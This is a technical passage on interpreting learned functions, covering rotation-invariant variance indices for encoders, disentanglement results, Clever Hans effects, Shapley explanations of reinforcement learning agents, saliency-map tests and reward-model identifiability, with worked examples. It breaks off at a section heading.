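Encoders produced the lists of numbers that made the image and text clusters hard to read. An encoder is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector called its representation. Search engines, clustering algorithms and classifiers then use the representation instead of the input. An encoder is usually trained to place similar inputs close together, or to keep enough information for a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the input, but neither goal gives any single coordinate a meaning.

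For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. One encoder returns them unchanged, and another turns the result by 45 degrees:

z = (x₁, x₂),

z′ = ( (x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 ).

| Output | Variance share of x₁ | Variance share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate of z | 100% | 0% |
| Second coordinate of z | 0% | 100% |
| First coordinate of z′ | 50% | 50% |
| Second coordinate of z′ | 50% | 50% |

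The rotation leaves all distances unchanged. The inputs (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart in z. In z′ they lie at (0, 0) and (−0.71, 4.95), which are also 5 apart. Nearest-neighbour search and k-means therefore give the same results with either encoder, although the two encoders' coordinates have completely different variance shares.

### Which representations are equivalent

Whether two representations are equivalent depends on what comes after the encoder. If later steps use only distances, rotating, reflecting or shifting the representation doesn't affect them. If a linear layer follows, as in most classifiers and language models, its weights can undo any invertible linear map, so stretching one axis need not change the output either.

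*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) sorts known results by these redundancies. Two classifiers, or two GPT-style language models, trained perfectly on unlimited data would have the same final-layer representations up to a linear map. Real training is never perfect, and two language models with nearly identical predictions can still have quite different representations. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove that the representations of retrained networks agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, plus an error that is smaller when the later layers distort distances less. They acknowledge that low distortion is hard to test for.

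### Adding up variance over the coordinates

Functional ANOVA still works for vectors if we decompose each coordinate separately and add up the variances:

summed share of S = Σₖ Var( f_S,ₖ ) / Σₖ Var( zₖ ).

The section on many classes used this formula for centred logits. In the example, x₁ contributes 1 + 0 to the numerator before the rotation and ½ + ½ after it, so its summed share is 50 percent both times. In general, rotations leave summed shares unchanged because the numerator is the average squared length of the vector f_S, which rotations preserve.

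Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, study these indices for independent inputs and ask whether the coordinates could have different weights. If the first coordinate of z had weight 2 and the second had weight 1, x₁ would have a share of two thirds, but swapping the axes would reduce it to one third. Equal weights are the only fixed choice that avoids this. *Sensitivity analysis in general metric spaces* accordingly calls the summed indices, in some sense, the only reasonable generalisation of Sobol indices to vectors. That is a little too strong, because Gamboa and colleagues also construct a second family of indices that rotation leaves unchanged, though these are harder to estimate.

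The simplest member of the second family is useful when a linear layer follows the encoder. It amounts to first whitening the representation, which means rotating and rescaling it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The summed shares then stay the same under any invertible linear map of the representation.

| Change to z = (x₁, x₂) | Distances | Share of x₁ in each coordinate | Summed share of x₁ | Summed share of x₁ after whitening |
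|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | Same | 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shift by a constant | Same | 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Stretch the first axis threefold | Different | 100% and 0% | 90% | 50% |

Whitening makes a direction with a thousandth of the original variance, perhaps only noise, count as much as the main one. If later steps depend on distances, the analyst should leave the representation as it is.

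Neither index shows the direction in which an input moves the representation. The encoders (x₁, x₂) and (x₁ + x₂, 0) both give each input a summed share of 50 percent. But in the second, a rise in x₁ can cancel a fall in x₂, so the representation does not distinguish the two inputs. If each main effect is drawn as a path through the representation space, the paths are perpendicular in the first encoder and run along the same line in the second. Rotating the representation does not change the angle between them.

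### Similarity to a reference point

An analyst can also reduce the vector to one meaningful number. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, use the inner product with the representation of a chosen input r:

g(x) = Σₖ fₖ(r) · fₖ(x).

Rotating the representation changes both factors but not the sum. Since g outputs a single number, Shapley values and similar methods apply to it directly. Crabbé and van der Schaar set r to the input they want to explain, so each input has its own g and its own explanation.

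They tested the scores on encoders for handwritten digits, heart recordings and small photographs. Masking the highest-scoring pixels or time steps changed the representation much more than masking random ones. They then trained encoders on the same digits for four tasks: reconstruction, removing noise, filling in gaps and classification. The correlations between the encoders' pixel scores were only 0.31 to 0.44, so the training task strongly affects which parts of an image an encoder uses.

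For a global account, the analyst can keep r fixed and let x vary. In the example, a reference point with representation (1, 0) gives g = x₁, and one with representation (1, 1) gives g = x₁ + x₂. Each correctly describes one aspect of the encoder. A full description needs as many reference points as the representation has dimensions, so for 512 dimensions it is more practical to pick a few inputs that matter to the reader, such as a typical member of each cluster.

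Inner products also depend on the choice of origin. If we add 5 to the second coordinate of every representation, the reference point (1, 0) becomes (1, 5), and g becomes x₁ + 5x₂ + 25. The variance share of x₂ rises from 0 to 96 percent, although no distance has changed. Subtracting the average representation first, or using distances instead of inner products, removes this dependence.

The choice of which number to explain matters as well. Gamboa and colleagues give the example of a point whose distance from the origin is uniform between 0 and 10 and whose angle is uniform between 0 and 90 degrees. The distance has a summed share of 52 percent, the angle 36 percent, and their interaction the rest. An analyst who explained only the squared length of the vector would find that the angle has no effect.

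### Formulas for a single latent neuron

Wetzel's formula search, which matches gradient directions, also works for a neuron inside a network. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied it to Siamese networks. A Siamese network consists of identical copies of one encoder and learns from triplets of an anchor, an input that belongs with it, and one that does not. Training pulls the first two representations together and pushes the third away.

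In the physics experiments, the anchor and its partner were measurements of one moving particle at two times. To recognise them as a pair, the encoder had to find a quantity that stays constant during the motion, such as energy. In the matrix experiments, the partner was the anchor matrix after a change of basis, which preserves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the determinant. The networks learned the trace first. To make them learn the determinant, Patel and Wetzel gave all the matrices in a triplet the same trace.

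| Constant quantity | Known formula | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of a 2×2 matrix | A₁₁ + A₂₂ | (A₁₁ + A₂₂)/(−0.878) |
| Determinant of a 2×2 matrix | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Energy of a mass on a spring | ½v² + ½x² | v² + x² |
| Energy with a stiffening spring | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Energy with an exponential force | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
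| Angular momentum in a plane | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
| Spacetime interval | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

All seven are correct up to a constant factor and small errors in the coefficients (the exact number in the exponential is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.693). The other five experiments, which included larger matrices and an electromagnetic field, also succeeded.

Two features of the set-up made success easier. First, Patel and Wetzel picked the formula closest to the known answer from each list of candidates. A researcher without the answer would look at the formula where the error drops most steeply, which was often, but not always, the same one. Second, every network had a single latent neuron, so there were no axes to rotate. A network with two latent neurons could store the sum of energy and angular momentum in one and their difference in the other, and a search on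 either neuron would return a mixture. A possible remedy is to look for formulas whose gradients are combinations of both neurons' gradients, since mixing the neurons does not change the set of such combinations.

### Can training find the right axes?

Many researchers have tried to train encoders whose coordinates already mean something. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate follows one factor behind the data, such as the size or colour of an object. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. The theorem assumes that there are at least two factors, that the factors are independent and have a probability density, and that the learner is given only the observations. Under these assumptions, infinitely many one-to-one functions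 mix all the factors yet leave their joint distribution unchanged.

The proof constructs such a function in three steps:

1. Convert each factor separately into a variable with a standard normal distribution.
2. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate depends on every old one. Independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation.
3. Convert each coordinate back to the original distribution.

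Suppose size and brightness are both uniform between 0 and 1. For an object with size 0.5 and brightness 0.9, converting to a standard normal scale gives 0 and 1.28. Rotating by 45 degrees turns these into −0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to 0.18 and 0.82 on the uniform scale. If the brightness falls to 0.5, both new factors become 0.5, so changing one original factor changes both new ones. The same images occur equally often under either description. An encoder that separates the original factors mixes the new ones, and vice versa.

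Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods based on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder and a decoder, and its training also pushes the representations towards a simple distribution, usually independent normal variables. Random starting values and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors, and they concluded that disentanglement needs assumptions about both the model and the data.

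Later work supplies such assumptions. One is that the factors are independent given extra information, such as a class label or the previous time step in a time series. Under suitable conditions, the factors can then be recovered up to a linear map, as *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) explains. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) builds this idea into a VAE. The extra information helps because it can make a rotation of the factors detectable. Suppose two normal factors both have variance 1 in one class, but variances of 1 and 4 in another. After a 45-degree rotation, they are still uncorrelated in the first class, but their correlation in the second is −0.6.

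A second kind of assumption restricts how the factors produce the observations. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require different factors to change the observation x in perpendicular directions:

(∂x/∂zᵢ) · (∂x/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

If x = (3z₁, z₂), changing z₁ and z₂ moves x along (3, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes these directions to (3, 1)/√2 and (−3, 1)/√2, whose inner product is −4, so they are no longer perpendicular. *From Core to Detail* (2026) uses the same idea to rule out rotations in models with normally distributed factors. But if x = (z₁, z₂), the directions stay perpendicular after any rotation, so requiring perpendicular directions is not enough by itself to rule out rotations.

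Simon and colleagues therefore add other conditions. If the factors are independent, at most one may be normally distributed. If they are dependent, every combination of their values must be possible. For example, a ball on a rectangular field can have any combination of the two Cartesian coordinates, but not every combination of distance and angle. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, distance and angle would meet the condition instead. Whether the factors are independent or dependent, the process must also be smooth and invertible, with no effect that appears only when several factors change together.

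Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the belief that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem is compatible with the result of Locatello and colleagues, which does not rule out disentanglement under this kind of assumption. However, real factors may not satisfy the assumption. For example, enlarging a blurry white spot and brightening it both lighten many of the same pixels, so size and brightness violate the assumption, although most people would call them separate factors. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) offers a range of related conditions, which identify groups of coordinates and need few assumptions about how the factors are distributed.

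Nelson and colleagues distinguish axes that match the true factors from axes that come out the same in every training run. An analyst who only wants to describe a given encoder needs only the second kind, since functional interpretability concerns what the encoder computes. To find reproducible axes, they whiten the representation and apply independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. If x₁ and x₂ in the opening example are uniform, ICA can undo the rotation, up to the order and signs of the axes, but if they are normal, every rotation gives the same distribution and ICA cannot recover the original axes. On artificial benchmarks, ICA applied to an ordinary autoencoder disentangled the factors about as well as some of the best specialised models.

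Even a disentangled coordinate can be hard to interpret from the pixels it uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 VAEs on each of two image data sets and computed a map of pixel scores for every coordinate. On images of simple shapes, stronger pressure to disentangle made the coordinates' maps more alike. They point out that an encoder can compute a shape's position and size from the same edges. A plot of the coordinate against position and size would be more informative than a pixel map.

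### Similar for the wrong reasons

Similarities can look sensible even when an encoder relies on irrelevant details. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle cues from its owner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem in four image encoders: CLIP, the model that misclassified an apple with a paper label on it; PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images; and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give altered copies of one image similar representations. The paper uses BiLRP, which traces the inner product of two representations back through the network to pairs of image regions.

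In the medical test, they trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The data combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. BiLRP showed that the encoder represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because both had writing on them. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 percent. It classified every NIH image correctly but only 75.2 percent of the GitHub images, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the healthy cases.

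That last figure rests on only 25 test images. The labelled data also contributed to the failure, because all the NIH images were negative and a classifier could do well just by recognising where an image came from. The experiment had no supervised network for comparison, so it does not show how much of the failure was due to the encoder. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a news item from the researchers' institute, traces the reliance on text to the original CLIP.

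The tests on ordinary photographs include a supervised network. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the image, and that all three encoders responded to the people in fish photographs instead of the fish. The researchers then added the logo to every truck image and kept only the fish images that contained people, with the classes rebalanced. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

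| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered only CLIP's accuracy, and removing the parts of CLIP that respond most to text raised its accuracy on the altered trucks to 85.0 percent. This is good evidence that the explanation had found a real cause. The differences between encoders also support Kauffmann and colleagues' view that the training method matters as well as the data. For example, SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from random crops, and a person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops of it.

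The study also covers a model with a very simple formula, which detects faulty products by their pixel-by-pixel distance from the nearest images of good ones. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 when the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The distances had depended partly on fine pixel noise, which the better method removed. Few people would have foreseen this from reading the formula, so a short formula over thousands of pixels is not necessarily easy to grasp in Räz's sense.

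### Layouts without a formula

Researchers often plot representations as points on a page, mostly with t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE finds which points are close neighbours in the original data, places all the points on the page, and moves them until neighbours on the page match neighbours in the data. It adjusts the coordinates directly, which means 20,000 numbers for 10,000 points. The result is a list of positions. Neither method normally produces an encoder, a formula that turns a new input into a position. Running t-SNE again with one more point can move all the others. Like a clustering procedure, t-SNE is a function of the whole data set, so a partial dependence curve for one point's position has no clear meaning.

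Standard UMAP adjusts positions in much the same way, starting from a network of nearest neighbours. Its software can add a new point by placing it among its neighbours and adjusting its position while the old points stay fixed. This rule is usable, but each new point requires a search through the old data and another optimisation, so the rule has no compact form that a person could read.

Parametric versions of both methods train a neural network to output the positions, with essentially the same goal. The trained network is an encoder with two outputs, and an analyst can compute its summed shares or its distances to a reference point for any input. It may fit the neighbourhoods less closely than the original methods do, because it cannot place each point freely. The axes remain arbitrary, since the goal depends only on distances between points, and rotating the layout does not change them.

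## Reinforcement learning: choosing the function and the states

A reinforcement learning agent helps to produce its own data, because each action affects which situation it meets next, whereas encoders and clusterings work on data collected beforehand. For instance, a driving agent that keeps its distance rarely sees an obstacle at close range. Understanding such an agent as a whole therefore requires choosing which function to describe and which situations to average over.

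At each step, the agent observes a state, such as the speed and position of a car, and takes an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The return is the sum of all future rewards,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the expected return from there under a given policy, and training looks for a policy with high values.

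### Four functions

| Function | Input | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | State | Action, or action probabilities | What will the agent do? |
| Value estimate | State | Predicted return | How well will things go from here, as far as one can tell? |
| Expected return under limited information | State, and the features the agent can observe | Average return it then achieves | What does the agent need to know to do well? |
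| Reward | State and action | One number | What does training encourage? |

The distinction between policy, value estimate and expected return comes from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), which calls them behaviour, prediction and outcome. The value estimate and the reward are the closest to regression, because each returns a single number and differences between those numbers are meaningful. A policy that chooses among a few separate actions is a multiclass classifier, and if it uses a softmax, its logits need centring like those of any other softmax classifier.

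Explaining a numeric code for a discrete action produces meaningless averages. If left, brake and right are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the average of left and right is brake. Beechey and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies that applied SHAP to the chosen action, and instead explain the probability of each action. For a continuous action such as braking force, whose average is meaningful, they explain the mean action.

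### Which states count

Suppose a driving agent has the policy

braking force = hazard + 0.2·slope,

where hazard and slope are independent and equal 0 or 1, and half of all states have a slope. The slope contributes a variance of 0.04 · 0.25 = 0.01. The contribution of hazards depends on how common they are.

| States with a hazard | Variance from hazard | Variance from slope | Hazard's variance share |
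|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.01 | 9% |

The policy is the same in every row, and a hazard always adds five times as much braking as a slope. If further training teaches the agent to avoid hazards, so that they occur in one state in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the hazard's share drops from 50 to 9 percent even though the braking formula has not changed.

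Shares computed over on-policy states describe what makes the agent's braking vary in normal operation, but they are a poor guide to safety, because a single missed hazard may end the episode. Suppose that failing to brake for a hazard reduces the return by 1,000 points and failing to brake for a slope reduces it by 1 point. With one hazard per 1,000 states, an agent that ignored hazards would lose 1 point per state on average, and one that ignored slopes would lose half a point. The hazard therefore matters more for the return even where it accounts for only 9 percent of the variance, so an analyst should report rare but dangerous states separately.

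Using only on-policy states also leaves part of the policy unexamined. Two policies may agree in every on-policy state but act differently after a road closure forces the agent onto an unfamiliar route.

### Shapley values for behaviour, prediction and outcome

To compute Shapley values, an analyst needs to decide what happens when the agent knows only some features of a state. Beechey and colleagues define this separately for each function:

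- For behaviour, take the on-policy states that share the known features, and average the probability of the action over them.
- For prediction, average the value estimate over the same states.
- For outcome, let the agent act on those average probabilities whenever it is in the state under study, and follow its normal policy everywhere else. Then compute the expected return.

Their example is a vehicle that passes two junctions. The sign at the first shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows. It loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map. The arrow and the distance receive equal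 Shapley values throughout.

| Function | Value of each feature, first junction | Value of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Value estimate | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Expected return | 0 | +2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect its expected return, since both turns are equally good. At the second, a vehicle that couldn't see the sign would leave the map half the time, and its expected return would fall from 9 to 4. The value estimate averages 8.5 over the two junctions, so the first sign lowers it by 0.5 and the second raises it by 0.5.

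The distance gets half the credit for the turns even though the vehicle follows only the arrows, because a right arrow always comes with 10 miles. If the analyst instead draws unknown features independently of the known ones, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets nothing. An engineer who wants to remove the distances from the signs would need this second result. But computing it requires the policy's output for a right arrow with 2 miles, a sign the vehicle never encounters. Beechey and colleagues mostly use on-policy averages for this reason.

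### Why the value estimate can mislead

Several early studies applied Shapley values to an agent's value function alone. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that the results can give no information about how the agent acts or performs.

In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid with two rows and two columns below the goal, and the best action is always to go north. The expected return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. For a square in the lower row, an observer who knows neither coordinate predicts a return of 8.5. Learning the row lowers the prediction to 8, and learning the column changes nothing, so the row has a Shapley value of −0.5 and the column has 0. Yet hiding the row from the agent would not change its return, because it goes north whatever it knows.

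Noughts and crosses shows the opposite error. Two perfect players always draw, so the value is zero in every position they reach, and all nine squares get a Shapley value of zero for the value estimate. But when the opponent has two marks in a line, the agent loses unless it sees them and blocks. The outcome values are correctly highest for these two squares.

A value estimate is still worth explaining to an operator who wants to know what predicts trouble. Explaining the policy answers a different question, and a feature's contribution can be positive in one explanation and negative in the other. Beechey and colleagues use a small version of Mastermind in which the agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and loses a point for each wrong guess. After each guess, it learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. In this example,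 the code is AB.

| Next guess | Most important features | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Empty bottom row | Positive | None | Negative |
| BA | "One letter in the right place" | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| AB | Second guess and its clues | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Before the second guess, the clue helps the agent choose well, which explains the positive values for behaviour and outcome. But it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one. The clue is therefore useful but also bad news, and only the prediction value reflects the bad news.

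Information can make an agent perform worse. In another grid from the 2023 article, the best move is east from the first square and north from all the others. In the square just east of the first, knowing the row without the column makes the agent more likely to go east instead of north, so the row has a negative outcome value.

### From single states to the whole policy

Each of these values explains a single state. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for behaviour and prediction, averaging the values over the on-policy states always gives zero, so the average cannot serve as a global explanation. In the road-sign example, each feature contributes −0.25 to the value estimate at one junction and +0.25 at the other. In general, revealing a feature raises the expected output in some states exactly as much as it lowers it in others, because the average of the group averages is the overall average.

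The standard remedies from regression still work. An analyst can plot the Shapley values against the feature, or average their absolute values or squares. Outcome values do not cancel out, because hiding information changes what the agent does. In the road-sign example, they average 1.25 points for each of the two features. Beechey and colleagues leave open how useful such averages are, but the sum of these two, 2.5 points, is the return that the vehicle would lose on average if it had to act blindly at one junction.

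The 2023 article also proposed a more global version of the outcome, in which the agent loses access to a feature in every state rather than just one. For the grid with one eastward move, this gives 1.43 for the column and 0.64 for the row. This version is better for deciding which sensor to improve, because a faulty sensor affects the whole journey, but it is less useful for explaining why the agent acts as it does in a particular state.

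### Costs and approximations

The exact calculation considers every subset of features and averages over every state. Minesweeper on a 4×4 board with two mines has 2¹⁶ subsets and about 175,000 states, so a single explanation requires roughly 11 billion combinations, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the feasible limit. In two successive positions, the square with the highest behaviour and outcome values was the only one whose number revealed where the second mine lay.

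*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces most of this work with two neural networks. The first learns to predict the policy's output when some features are hidden. The second learns to predict the Shapley values for any state, using the first network's outputs. On a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where the exact Shapley values are available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. For action probabilities, the typical error is therefore less than 0.1, which is good enough to find the main features but not to rank those with small effects.

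They then trained the networks on games with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest game has at least 280 billion states. Each network needed around a million updates, and larger games did not need more. Nobody can compute the exact values at this scale, so a low training error only shows that the second network's output matches the first's. Replacing the first network with single random samples halved the training time on the small game and removed the error that the first network could introduce.

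Explanations of an agent that is still learning go out of date, so the networks that produce them need further training. When these networks received only one or two updates for each update of the agent, their error rose sharply as the agent improved, but with ten or fifty it stayed fairly low.

An example from Beechey and Şimşek shows how hard it is to check an explanation by whether it sounds sensible. The agent is about to make its fifth guess at a four-letter code of As, Bs and Cs. According to the explanation, its second, third and fourth guesses have the most influence and its first has almost none. The first guess is still needed, because the later clues leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the first guess (AACA, with one letter in the right place and none misplaced) rules out CCBC. Beechey and Şimşek, however, attribute its low influence to its being redundant. The agent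 then guessed CCCB. It may have ignored the first clue and been lucky, or the approximation may have missed the clue's influence. Changing that clue and checking whether the guess changes would help to tell which.

The 2023 article had a similar problem. It gave a plausible reason why a taxi's y coordinate mattered more to the agent than its x coordinate, but in 2025 Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates.

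### Testing claims from saliency maps

Researchers often use saliency maps to explain agents that take pixels as input and play video games. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used them in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. In 11 papers they found 46 claims about agents, 40 of which offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 came with further experiments.

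They then tested three such claims by changing the state of the game itself, such as the position of a wall, and letting the game draw the new screen. Most saliency methods instead blur or mask pixels, which produces screens the game could never show. The agents played two Atari games, and the researchers used three kinds of saliency map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. When the agent has nearly broken through the wall, the maps highlight the tunnel it has made, and a popular interpretation is that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways, which also moved the tunnel. If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the highlighting should have moved with it, but instead its strength varied with the tunnel's location. The highlighting also didn't follow the tunnel when they moved the ball and paddle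 along with the wall.

In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes lowered the agent's performance by different amounts, but the score stayed about as salient as before. Over 1,000 frames, the salience of enemies had no substantial relation to their distance from the player, although the maps had seemed to highlight nearby enemies more. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect on their salience.

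These results cover one type of agent in two simple games, and they show more about saliency maps than about the agents. In the Breakout test, for instance, the researchers measured how the highlighting moved but not how the paddle did, so the agent might still aim at tunnels in some positions. Testing the policy directly would require moving the tunnel and recording the agent's actions. But the experiments do support the conclusion that a saliency map can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. A map describes how sensitive the policy is to pixels on one screen, while "the agent aims at tunnels" is a claim about thousands of screens, many of which may never have come up in the agent's own play.

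Beechey and colleagues follow this advice in Minesweeper. Some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome values, perhaps because seeing them as unopened makes the agent more likely to open them. A separate calculation confirmed that it did increase the probability of the agent opening these squares.

### What preference data leave open

The designer of a game usually writes the reward function, so it doesn't need interpreting. Developers of language models often have no formula for the reward, so they learn a reward function from people's choices. A human judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model's policy assigns probabilities to answers, and reinforcement learning then trains it to produce answers that score well.

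The usual assumption about the judges, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))),

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the reward. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. We can therefore add any number c(x) to all the rewards for a prompt, and a different number for each prompt, without changing the fit to the data.

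Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat such rewards as equivalent and show that they also lead to the same policy. If training keeps the new policy close to a starting policy π₀, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where β controls how strongly training penalises departures from π₀, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding c(x) to the rewards leaves this policy unchanged, just as adding the same function to all the logits leaves a softmax unchanged.

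This affects any global description of a reward model. Suppose two prompts have the same average score, and answer A scores 1 point more than answer B on each. The choice of answer then accounts for all the variance. If we add 10 to both scores for one prompt, the prompt accounts for 99 percent of the variance and the answer for 1 percent, although every preference is the same. Subtracting each prompt's average score over a fixed set of answers before computing anything else avoids this problem, as does explaining differences between answers.

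*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem is more general, because many reward functions fit several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, equally well even when the data is unlimited. Whether this matters depends on how the reward function is used. The constant for each prompt is harmless in training, but would matter to a company that blocked every answer scoring below a fixed number.

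### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A reward model for text has too many possible inputs to list, but an analyst can fix the prompt and list every answer that is one token (a word or word fragment) long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabularies of ten leading reward models as a response. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

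Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put variants of "love" and "wonder" at the top and mostly violent words and slurs at the bottom. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and put many fragments of computer code last. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". A list of typical answers would probably have missed these low scores, because nobody would think to include such words.

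The researchers repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The models did not treat the two as opposites, and some words, such as "sonder" and "depends", scored well for both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for positive or negative meaning, common words still scored higher in eight of the ten models for "worst", but in only two for "best".

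The unknown constant limits one of their comparisons. For one model, the best three-token answer they found scored 9.4 for "greatest" and 4.6 for "worst", and they describe lower scores like this as a pattern. Different constants for the two prompts could produce the whole gap. The constant doesn't affect rankings within a prompt.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 54 prompts and looked at words from established psychological lists. For positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way. When the researchers trained new reward models from both with identical data, the difference shrank early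 in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. In their experiments, mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more. In practice, preference data therefore leave more of the reward undetermined than a constant per prompt, and the original language model helps to determine what they leave open.

The enumeration covers only one-token answers to a given prompt, but it gives the exact output for each, without sampling or a surrogate. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are already 16 billion two-token answers to the same prompt. For longer answers, the 2025 study used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Two searches for the best reply to "What is the best thing ever?" started from different text and ended at scores of 9.7 and 9.3, so at least one had not found the maximum. Such a search finds extreme answers but does not show how the scores of other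 answers are distributed.

Most tokens in the list are fragments that no language model would give as an answer, but a ranking of the full vocabulary gives each of them the same weight as "love". When comparing two language models, the 2026 study therefore weights each token by how likely the models are to produce it. To find out what a reward model encourages during training, an analyst should likewise score answers that the language model being trained produces, and repeat the analysis as those answers change.

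## Reinforcement learning: replacing a policy with a readable one

Besides using Shapley values or saliency maps, which leave the agent's policy unchanged, an analyst can fit a readable surrogate to the policy, such as a small decision tree, a short program or a formula. The surrogate may only explain the original policy, which still chooses the actions, or it may replace it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes surrogates for an opaque policy from policies that are readable in themselves. As with the threshold trees for clusters, a surrogate that replaces the original becomes the function to understand. But its actions also affect which states it encounters next, so small differences from the original policy can have large effects.

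### How small errors add up

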